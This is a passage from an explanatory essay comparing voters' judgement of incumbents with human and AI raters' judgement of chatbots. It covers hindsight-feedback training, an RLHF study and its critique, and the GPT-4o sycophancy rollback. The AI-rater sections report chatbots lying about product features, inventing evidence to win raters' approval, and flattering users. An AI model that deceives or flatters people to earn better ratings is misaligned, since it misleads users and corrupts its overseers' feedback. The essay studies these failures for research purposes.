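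In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally reduce a president's vote. They argued that the 1916 attacks mattered because they caused heavy local losses and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not dealing with them. They had left out Essex County because its Democratic boss, unlike the other county leaders, had worked against Wilson in 1912, which made that year's vote a poor baseline. When they allowed for immigrant and urban voters in several other ways, they again found that Wilson lost about 3 points. They also objected that Fowler and Hall had not said what else could have turned the Jersey Shore against Wilson that year.

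The town comparison depends heavily on Seaside Park, where 90 people voted in 1916. Achen and Bartels had excluded it because they thought it had split in two since 1912. Fowler and Hall found that its boundaries had not changed, and including it cut the estimated loss in the shore towns from 12.8 points to 5.6. Achen and Bartels answered that people in neighbouring Seaside Heights must have voted in Seaside Park in 1912, because their official polling place was across the bay, a trip of more than 11 miles on two trains. When Seaside Heights, which was strongly Republican, began voting separately in 1913, the Democratic share in Seaside Park jumped by 10 points.

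This research probably justifies leaving Seaside Park out. But a result that depends on where a few dozen people voted is weak evidence about voters in general. When Fowler and Hall compared shore and inland towns across all four beach counties, the difference almost disappeared. Achen and Bartels declined to assess that comparison because Fowler and Hall had given few details about how they classified the towns.

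The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019), sided mostly with Fowler and Hall. He thought Achen and Bartels had misunderstood the test on elections without shark attacks. The test shows how often such gaps appear anyway, so it doesn't need to identify another cause. He added that the data are consistent with either no effect or a real one, and that people making a surprising claim have to supply the evidence. The argument has continued, most recently in *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), an article in American Politics Research on the attacks and the tourist trade.

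The narrower claim is also less alarming. If voters punished Wilson only where they had lost income and heard that he was to blame, they were behaving much as they do in any recession. Achen and Bartels reply that sharks are just one example, and that they found voters usually punished the government for droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century. But they found no punishment for the Spanish flu of 1918, and criticised voters for that too, arguing that a reasonable electorate could have held its leaders responsible. Fowler and Hall object that a theory is very hard to test if it counts voters as wrong whether or not they punish the government.

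### College football

A football result should be a cleaner test than a disaster, since it does most people no harm and no one expects the government to respond to it. Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010), in *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance*, compared election results with the scores of local college football teams. A win in the ten days before the election gave the incumbent an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote in races for president, senator and governor. They also used betting odds to separate surprising results from expected ones, because a strong team's win might reflect lasting features of the place.

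An experiment within a survey suggested that mood was the cause. When the researchers made people more aware of why they felt as they did, irrelevant events had less effect on their opinions. If this is right, voters whose football team wins feel content and mistake that feeling for satisfaction with the government.

Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes reasoned that a real effect should be stronger where people care more about college football. But writing for Good Authority about their 2015 paper, they reported that the estimated effect was larger in counties that cared less about it. The effect was just as large when the incumbent was not running again, and just as large elsewhere in the state as in the team's home county. They also found no effect from professional football, which is more popular than the college game. They concluded that the original finding was most likely a false positive,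 produced by chance.

Two of the original researchers, Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo, later re-examined the question with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber. They pooled new observations with the old ones and ran analyses close to the original. In *Update on estimates of effects of college football games on election outcomes* (2022), Fowler summarized the results as weaker than before but still mostly in the expected direction. Graham and colleagues thought this mostly supported the original hypothesis.

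Fowler and Montagnes disagreed in *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, published in The Journal of Politics. Part of the dispute is about how to treat the data that first suggested the effect. If a gambler becomes suspicious of a coin after eight heads in ten tosses, then gets five heads in ten more, the pooled record of 13 heads in 20 leans towards heads only because of the tosses that raised the suspicion. Fowler and Montagnes therefore give more weight to the new data. In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, Graham and colleagues defend using the full sample and concentrating on the tests that theory favours most. They also say that their critics misclassified some years as new, but they agree that the evidence on irrelevant events is weaker than earlier research suggested.

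How much anyone should now believe depends partly on how plausible the idea seemed at the start. Suppose that only 5% of such ideas are true, that a study detects a true effect 80% of the time, and that it wrongly reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. After one positive study, the probability that the idea is true is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%.

The original finding would greatly raise the probability of a real effect, but only to slightly below 50%. According to a later post on The Journal of Politics blog, the evidence since 2010 should lower that probability again, arguably to below where it started. Müller and Kneafsey (2021) give another reason for doubt in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*. They matched sports results with nearly a century of Irish elections and found evidence that the results were irrelevant to the vote.

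### What a disaster can reveal

Even a solid finding that incumbents lose votes because of disasters would not prove that voters are irrational. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg point out in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2017) that an event can change what voters are able to learn about an official. For example, voters can learn from a flood whether the governor maintained the levees, even though the flood is not the governor's fault.

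Suppose voters think that 60% of incumbents maintain the levees well, and that a challenger has a 50% chance of doing so. In a dry year they learn nothing more, so they re-elect every incumbent. When a flood comes, it does severe damage in 20% of places with good levees and 70% of places with bad ones. Where the damage is severe, the chance that the incumbent maintained the levees well is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 30%,

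so voters choose the challenger. Where the damage is light, the chance is 80%, and they keep the incumbent. Severe damage occurs in 40% of flooded places, so only 60% of incumbents there survive, compared with all of them in dry places.

A researcher who compared flooded and dry places would find that floods cost incumbents votes, even though nobody in this example blames a governor for the rain. Floods could also help incumbents. If voters had initially thought there was only a 40% chance that the incumbent was good, they would have removed every incumbent in a dry year, but a flood would have let half of them prove themselves.

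Ashworth and colleagues conclude that the case against voters is premature at best. Their argument works well for floods and droughts. It may also work for the sharks, since Fowler suggests that people on the Jersey Shore could have learned that the government would not help them in a crisis. It is much harder to apply to football, because voters learn nothing about a senator from a lost game, and this makes the dispute over football important.

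The argument shows that a rational voter could react this way, but not that actual voters do. If voters use floods to learn which governments prepared well, those governments should gain support, but the evidence that they do is discouraging.

### Relief and preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. By these estimates, a government that neglected useful preparedness work would expose people to damage worth far more than the money it saved, and would lose no votes for it.

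The finding concerns voters' average response to spending, and spending is only a rough measure of preparedness. A government can waste money on a badly designed flood barrier, or save a town cheaply by banning building on low ground. Some voters may also reward a mayor or governor for work that federal money paid for. Still, the finding counts against the idea that voters will work out from the damage how well the government prepared.

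Voters could fail to reward preparedness because they don't want it or because they don't notice it. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* supports the second explanation. It draws on 2022 work by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who found that voters were more interested in paying for preparedness than legislators supposed. This is consistent with the election results, because people may want strong levees without knowing whether their government has built them, whereas a family that receives a relief cheque knows at once. The remedy would then be to make preparedness visible before a disaster, for example by publishing inspection results for each town's levees, without needing to change voters' priorities.

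### The last year of a term

Economic results are easier to see than a flood that never happened, but voters may look at too little of the record. Many studies have found that growth in the election year affects American presidential elections far more than growth over the whole term. A president whose country grows by 3% a year for three years and then not at all leaves the economy about 9% larger. One whose country has no growth for three years and then grows by 3% leaves it only 3% larger, but a voter who looks only at the last year will prefer the second president.

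Voters also learn less about the president from a single year's growth than from a four-year average. If luck typically moves annual growth by 2 percentage points in either direction, and each year's luck is independent of the next year's, its typical effect on a four-year average is 2 / √4 = 1 point. A voter who uses the last year alone gets twice as much noise. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, compares the result to choosing a president largely "by the toss of a coin".

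In *Substituting the End for the Whole*, Healy and Lenz (2014) found, using surveys and experiments, that voters meant to judge presidents on growth over the whole term. That figure was hard to come by, so they unintentionally used election-year growth instead. When Healy and Lenz gave people the total, the extra weight on the election year disappeared. This counts against defending these voters on the grounds that recent growth might be a better guide to the future.

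This is one of the more encouraging findings about voters, because it suggests that much of the problem lies in how governments and journalists report the figures. Healy (2014) proposes reporting total income growth over a president's term alongside the annual figure. That would cost almost nothing, but people may respond more to a clear number they read in a survey than to the same number heard during a campaign.

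The finding about election years is open to dispute. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* compares different starting points for judging the economy and finds voters less short-sighted than the usual account suggests. Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. A voter's opinion of the economy in the fourth year may reflect memories of the first, so a strong link between recent opinions and votes doesn't show that voters have forgotten the earlier years.

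### Judging in a laboratory game

Researchers can rarely rule out a sensible reason for an odd-looking vote in a real election. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (2012), Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz removed most of these reasons by using a game in which an "allocator" paid participants varying amounts over a series of rounds. Participants then chose whether to keep that allocator or replace it with a new one for the remaining rounds. The researchers told participants to weigh all past payments equally, and participants earned more if they chose well.

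Suppose one allocator paid an average of 110 tokens a round in the first half and 90 in the second, while another paid 90 and then 110. Their records are equally good. But in the first experiment, participants who learned about the coming choice late gave too much weight to recent payments, compared with participants who knew about it earlier, so they would tend to favour the second allocator. This may be partly because people who don't know they will have to judge a record have little reason to keep track of it.

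In the second experiment, participants won or lost money in a lottery unrelated to the allocator, and the result influenced whether they kept the allocator. This is a small-scale version of the football effect, but Ashworth and colleagues' defence does not apply here, because the lottery revealed nothing about the allocator. In the third experiment, rhetoric that drew attention to recent performance led participants to give it more weight and the overall record less.

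These results make all three biases more believable, but they can't show how large each one is in an election. A game lacks the parties, newspapers and opponents that remind people what an incumbent did three years ago, and the campaign professionals who try to make them forget. The participants showed these biases even though they had the information they needed and a reason to use it, so making good information available is probably not enough. Healy and Lenz's remedy worked when people received the single figure they wanted, which suggests that the form of the information matters as much as access to it.

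### When voters can judge results

Voters come closest to meeting the requirements for judging by results when the result is something they feel or can easily look up, such as their income or a relief payment. They do badly when success means that nothing happened. For the economy, they may be able to judge a whole term if someone adds up the results for them.

It is less clear whether voters can connect results to the right official. Neither the shark studies nor the football studies now strongly support the general claim that they can't, though both once seemed to. The evidence from droughts and the laboratory lottery still gives some reason for concern. Voters are likely to do better when they can compare their government with others. *Governing in the face of a global crisis* (Duch, Loewen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how citizens assigned responsibility for governments' handling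 of Covid-19, points out that people can judge a government's performance in such a crisis relative to that of other governments. If unemployment rises by 3 points at home and 5 points in similar countries, a voter who knows both figures has reason to credit the government despite the bad result, while one who knows only the first may vote out a government that did well.

Voters must also be willing to act on what they see. Moreira finds in *Polarization Shields Incumbents* that the economy affects votes less when parties are further apart. A voter who thinks the opposition would be far worse may reasonably forgive a recession, but this weakens the threat of losing office that is supposed to keep officials working.

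Loyalty can also affect the judgement itself. In the experiments reported in *The Road to Reelection Is Paved with Good Intentions* (Andrews and Bokemper, 2025), participants rewarded incumbents for good intentions as well as for outcomes. Rewarding intentions could make judging by results less unfair to unlucky officials. But when the researchers introduced competition between groups, participants rewarded good intentions only in incumbents from their own group.

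Voters' errors are more dangerous when officials can predict them. A president can try to time a boom for election year, or spend money on disaster relief that would have done more good if spent on preparedness. Blaming an incumbent for a shark attack is a less serious error, because officials can't control when one happens. In Ferejohn's model, voters keep some control over officials even though they can't tell effort from luck.

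## Whether AI raters judge results well

Voters give too much weight to the last year of a term, but they have lived through that year when they vote. Raters usually score a chatbot's advice before anyone has followed it, so their rating is partly a forecast based on what the chatbot has just said. A chatbot can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the rater too hopeful about the results.

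To test whether hindsight ratings avoid this problem, Liang, Hu and colleagues trained some chatbots on immediate ratings and others on hindsight ratings (*RLHS*, 2025).

### A customer who needs an 8K television

In the main task, a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, though some entries are marked "not specified". The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products meet it. Some customers also want the cheapest suitable product.

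Liang and colleagues scored how well each customer did, and they call this score the customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third cost $1,010 but its listing didn't give the resolution. Buying the $1,438 television would score 1, and buying the $1,860 one would score 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

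A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated the chatbots during training, with no human raters. It played a customer who visited two shops, talked to each shop's chatbot, decided what to buy and chose the shop whose service it preferred. It stated this preference straight after the conversations in the immediate version, and after learning whether its purchase met the requirement in the hindsight version. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and another 1,000 to check the training.

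With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction with Llama-2-7B rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while their average utility fell to −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18. In a conversation about the three televisions above, the immediate-feedback chatbot told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution. The hindsight chatbot recommended the $1,438 set.

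Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific to shop with the two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person used one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

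| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Nobody could have told from the immediate ratings which chatbot was worse. The worse chatbot's average was 0.05 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have lacked the same fact. Immediate ratings rose with utility among people who used the hindsight chatbot, but the researchers found no significant link among those who used the other one.

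These 200 people tested chatbots trained on a simulated customer's ratings, so the study doesn't directly show the effect of training on human hindsight ratings. To justify using a simulated customer, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with it every time. But with only ten scenarios, a simulated customer that agreed with the majority three times in four would still have about a 6% chance of matching all ten.

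The task is also unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because the customer has one clear requirement and a single sentence can reveal whether the product meets it. But customers who bought nothing received no further information, so they would never have found out if the chatbot had wrongly put them off a good product.

Liang and colleagues describe a failure of this kind with a simulated customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight chatbot said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so a customer who learned only how this purchase turned out had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. The researchers also tried giving the simulated customer full product information, but few real shoppers get that. Like voters who don't know how similar countries have fared, shoppers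 can tell whether a result is bad more easily than whether it could have been better.

### Simulating the result

Because waiting for real results can be slow or dangerous, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what would happen after each purchase. They argue that the simulation helps even if it is sometimes wrong, because the chatbot can't influence it.

Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution. If the chatbot lies about this, the customer buys the television, and would rate the service 5 straight away but 1 on learning the truth. If the chatbot is honest, the customer leaves without buying and gives it a 3. Immediate ratings reward the lie, by 5 to 3. Now suppose the customer rates the chatbot after a simulation that gets the resolution wrong 20% of the time. The lie earns an average of

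0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8,

while honesty still earns 3. Lying would pay only if the simulation were wrong more than half the time. (The ratings here are invented.) The chatbot's claim changes what the customer expects, but it doesn't change the 20%, provided the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

The researchers tested this by replacing the large simulator with the model they were training, Llama-2-7B. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately, but customers' utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback. Developers may therefore be able to get most of the benefit without a second, more capable model.

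But the developer still depends on an AI system to estimate what would have happened. The chatbot can't persuade the simulator to make an error, but training can exploit errors the simulator already makes. If the simulator overrates one brand, chatbots that recommend that brand will get better ratings, even if everything they say about it is true. A simulator built from the same model as the chatbot is also likely to share the chatbot's misconceptions.

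This mattered little in the shopping task, because the researchers had invented the products and knew every feature. Nobody has such complete information about whether a letter will persuade a landlord to return a deposit, so a simulator would have to guess. Liang and colleagues accept that their method needs further work for long chains of events with complicated causes. A developer could at least check a sample of the simulator's predictions, for example by asking a few hundred tenants whether they got their deposits back.

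### Can ordinary training teach a model to mislead its raters?

The best-known evidence from human raters comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

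RLHF made the models hardly any better at the reading or programming task, but raters approved of their work more often. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the reading task and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task. After one version of the training, raters in the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The model's work became harder to judge after RLHF. It supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the student raters relied more on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed every test a student wrote. The raters hadn't become lazier, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

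Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the reading task, the training software kept only about the first tenth of a typical passage, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to work out the right answer. The reward model's input left out the passage entirely. Training could therefore do little to reward correct answers, but it could still reward persuasive arguments.

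They repeated one of the reading experiments with these problems fixed, and the model's accuracy rose along with its reward. They had also switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. When they put the cuts back but kept those other changes, accuracy was lower, but training didn't reduce it, unlike in the original experiment. The bugs may explain only part of the difference. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with human raters or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the programming problems too.

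The original researchers replied that many developers shorten texts this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check it. That is a reasonable way to study judges who see only an argument, but the people in the experiment could read the passage.

This criticism doesn't undermine the human measurements. People with only a few minutes accepted more wrong answers from one model than from another, even though they had a financial incentive to judge correctly. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the more misleading model has lost most of its support. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt that the experiment shows how often models become misleading when developers train them on hired raters' judgements, and they think the danger is better established for feedback from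 users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The company withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

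In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes seemed to have weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. It said that other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory of its users, may also have contributed. Nobody has published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

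Users live with the results of ChatGPT's advice, so by Aristotle's argument they should judge it better than contractors could. But they rated the advice before they had seen its results. A user praised by a chatbot for deciding to quit a job can click thumbs-up immediately, but may not learn for months whether quitting was a mistake. Asking users instead of contractors therefore solves only part of the problem, because it also matters when they are asked.

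A few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none named flattery as the problem. The standard evaluations looked good but didn't measure flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company sided with the users and released the update. It now calls this the wrong decision and says testers' doubts can block a release even when the numbers look good.

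Feedback from wider use also helped expose the problem. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, monitored how people used it and reacted to it, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. So immediate reactions still help catch faults that people notice. For faults that people enjoy, the first account proposed weighting users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which is close to a hindsight rating.

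More recent evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as the chatbot confirming a delusion, made up 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

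Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". A hindsight rating would record this regret. But Sharma and colleagues also found people who had adopted conspiracy theories with the chatbot's encouragement and acted on them. Users who never find out that they were misled have no reason to regret the conversation, so their later ratings would probably be as favourable as their first.

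### Learning from what happened

Other recent work tries to avoid waiting for results. *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, trains models to forecast past events. It gives the model only information from before a cut-off date, asks whether something will happen, and rewards the forecast according to what did happen. A language model may still help to establish the outcome, but it can use evidence that didn't exist at the cut-off date. An ordinary AI grader has only the information the forecaster had and may share its mistakes.

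The method suits forecasts because the model's prediction doesn't affect the outcome, but advice can affect it. A developer might learn from old records that a tenant sent a firm letter and recovered the deposit, but not whether a politer letter would also have worked. The developer needs to know that to reward one draft over the other. Comparing many tenants would help, but only if those who sent firm letters were otherwise similar to those who sent polite ones.

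A developer can also watch people use what a model has made. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) trained models on either critiques drawn from recordings of people using an interface or feedback that people gave directly. One model completed 145 of 184 test tasks before training, 139 after training on direct feedback, and 156 after training on the critiques from recordings. A second model completed 154, 159 and 167. The second model's 8-task difference between the two kinds of training could easily be due to chance, and direct feedback did better with both models on a small test of first attempts.

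The result still fits Aristotle's point about the pilot and the rudder. A person who clicks the wrong button three times has revealed a fault without describing it or even noticing it. But recordings capture only what goes wrong during use, so they might not show that an easy-to-use budgeting tool gives bad advice about pensions.

### Work with no clear result

Developers need human judgement most for work that software can't check, such as deciding which research question to pursue. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The paper is about AI's abilities rather than raters, but the difference between these kinds of task also affects anyone who wants to judge by results. Raters may be left with work whose results are late, disputed or hard to recognise,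 since a developer may not need them when results are clear.

Even a checkable result can miss part of what people want. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that AI agents had written and that passed the tests in a well-known benchmark. Agents have improved since, but a maintainer may still care about things that no test covers, such as whether colleagues can understand the code.

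Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing power for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and firmly rejected both. Among other faults, the agents presented weak negative results from small datasets as real findings.

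Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because ordinary expert review is unreliable. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, assessed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. The graders had spent months on the same question for their own papers and could tell in detail whether an agent had made progress. However, they knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach. A lay rater would presumably have found it much harder to tell a weak negative result from a real finding.

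AI graders don't yet fill this gap. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs for research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models in this work were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

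Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, thinks people make too much of the contrast between checkable and uncheckable tasks. On this view, how far a task can be checked is a matter of degree, and AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check ones. Training on those tasks still works but takes longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. This may well be right about AI's abilities. It gets some support from Liang and colleagues' experiments, in which honesty spread from shopping advice to general tests of truthfulness.

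But for judges, the extra time is a serious drawback. The simulated customer made its thousands of comparisons of shopping advice in a little over two days. Kirgis and colleagues needed six days of an agent's work and then days of an expert's attention for each paper they graded, so they studied only two.

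## How agents change their conduct when they know what is judged

Judges can look at an agent's conduct instead of waiting for results, or they can look at both. Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that when the problem is getting an agent to work hard, more information about the agent never hurts the principal. But *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) found that observing the agent's conduct can hurt the principal when the agent is an expert who wants to seem able. Such an expert may ignore useful information and do whatever people expect of an able expert, which is a form of pandering.

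### An expert who wants to seem able

Prat's abstract example fits a fund manager who has to bet on whether a company's share price will rise or fall. Rises and falls are equally likely. A good manager always recognises a coming fall, but before a rise, a good manager's hunch is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's hunch is no better than a coin toss in either case. Half of all managers are good, but none of them knows which kind they are. All they want is for investors to think they are good.

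Suppose investors see only whether each bet made money. If managers follow their hunches, good ones are right three quarters of the time, since they are always right before a fall and right half the time before a rise. Bad ones are right half the time. The average is 5/8. After a winning bet, investors should think that

P(good | right) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 3/5,

and after a losing one that

P(good | wrong) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

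(Prat's paper gives 2/5 for the second figure, apparently a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Managers who want a good reputation should therefore try to be right, and the best way to do that is to follow the hunch.

Now suppose investors also see which way each manager bet. If managers still followed their hunches, investors would form these beliefs:

| Manager's bet | Chance that the manager is good if the price falls | Chance that the manager is good if the price rises |
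|---|---|---|
| Fall | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Rise | 0 | 1/2 |

A manager who bets on a rise just before a fall must be bad, because a good one would have seen the fall coming. Good and bad managers are equally likely to bet on a fall just before a rise, so that mistake doesn't show which kind a manager is.

Consider a manager with a hunch that the price will rise. The hunch is right two times in three. Betting on a rise would give the manager an average reputation of

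1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3,

while betting on a fall would give

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9.

The manager bets on a fall, even though this bet will probably lose money. Managers with the opposite hunch do the same, so everyone bets on a fall and is right half the time. Investors lose money, and because they know that every manager bets the same way, they learn nothing from the bets or the results about which managers are good. They still think each manager has an even chance of being good.

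In Prat's model, every manager could also bet on a rise if investors would think badly of anyone who didn't. This outcome is less natural, and investors do no better from it.

### When it helps to see more

The example depends on good managers being much better at spotting falls than rises. If they also recognised at least three quarters of rises, managers would again seem most able by following their hunches. Investors would then gain from seeing the bets, because they could judge managers more accurately without changing how managers behaved.

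Investors who would gain from not seeing managers' bets may find it hard not to look. Once managers have bet honestly, their bets always tell investors something about their ability. Prat shows that investors are most tempted to look when one kind of bet is much better evidence of ability than the other, which is also when managers are most likely to pander. Investors therefore have to commit in advance not to look.

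Observing an expert's conduct is more dangerous when results come late or can't be seen, because only the fear of failure discourages the expert from copying what able people do. Prat gives the example of a health reform, whose provisions are public at once but whose effects take years to appear. An official may choose the reform that sounds most expert and be out of office before anyone knows whether it worked. *Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) reached a similar conclusion about presidents, who are more tempted to follow public opinion against their own information when voters probably won't learn the result before the election.

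Seeing results can also do harm. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that it may push an expert to choose whatever is most likely to be correct, even when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a flood, a needless evacuation costs $1 million, and failing to evacuate before a flood costs $20 million. On average, evacuating costs $0.8 million and staying put costs $4 million. But an official who wants to be right as often as possible will advise staying put, because that is the right call 80% of the time.

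Fox and Van Weelden also find that when one state of the world is much more likely than the other, a judge should see the expert's action or its consequences, but not both. The flood example suggests that a judge might still see results and avoid the problem by scoring the official on the damage done instead of the number of correct predictions.

Prat cites some evidence from outside these models. In a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. This was surprising because professionals monitor pension funds closely, while mutual funds have many small investors who mostly look at yearly returns. Pension fund managers had to explain their strategies to these professionals, so they may have chosen ones that were easy to defend. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

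### Voters who can see what politicians do

Politicians may behave differently when voters are better informed. In Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's main model, some politicians are moderates, who always carry out the policy the voter wants, and the rest are extremists. An incumbent chooses a policy, the voter keeps or replaces the incumbent, and the winner governs for a final term. The winner faces no further election, so the voter wants a moderate in office for that term.

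If the voter can see the policy, a politician who departs from what the voter wants reveals that they are an extremist. An extremist therefore either copies a moderate exactly or gives up on re-election and does as they please. If the voter sees only how well life has gone, which also depends on luck, a small concession slightly improves the extremist's chance of re-election, so the extremist compromises.

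Suppose the voter wants a policy of 0, the extremist incumbent wants 1, an extremist challenger would want −1, and half of all politicians are moderates. The voter's loss is the square of the policy's distance from 0. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita's formulas give the following results, depending on how much weight everyone puts on the final term.

| Weight on final term | What the voter sees | Extremist's first policy | Chance of a moderate in the final term | Voter's average loss |
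|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Policy and results | 1 | 75% | 0.45 |
| 20% | Results only | 0.81 | 56% | 0.35 |
| 40% | Policy and results | 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 40% | Results only | 0.60 | 54% | 0.30 |

When the final term counts for 20%, an extremist whose policy the voter can see doesn't compromise. The voter can then remove every extremist, but only after a bad first term, and would have done better without seeing the policy. At 40%, re-election is worth enough for the extremist to copy a moderate. The voter gets a good first term but can't tell extremists from moderates when deciding whom to re-elect. On average, the voter still does better by seeing the policy.

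Both extremists adjust how they govern to what the voter can see, and this changes how much the voter learns about them. They are not pandering in the usual sense, because a worse policy never wins them more votes.

Voters' irrational stubbornness can maintain a useful threat, and other mistakes can help too. If voters blame the government for bad luck that they should know it didn't cause, such as a football defeat, elections become more random. An extremist incumbent whose policy is almost certain to lose might normally see no point in a small concession, but the added randomness makes a concession more likely to lead to being re-elected. In the model, voters who make this mistake can do better than rational ones when extremists are very extreme, moderates are rare and the final term matters little.

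Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita warn against concluding that today's voters would be better off knowing less or reasoning badly. In their model, more information would help voters if politicians behaved the same way whatever voters could see. They argue that judging how well a democracy works requires evidence of how politicians respond to voters, not just evidence of voters' competence. In Prat's example too, investors draw the right conclusions from what they see, but they lose because managers bet differently once investors can see the bets.

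### Rewarding steps or answers

AI developers face a similar choice when they train a model to reason. A model asked how many tiles a bathroom floor needs may write several lines of working and then a number. Developers can give feedback on the final answer, which rewards the model if the number is right, or on the steps, which rewards it for each correct line. The final answer is roughly the model's result and the steps are part of its conduct, although the written steps may not show how the model reached its answer.

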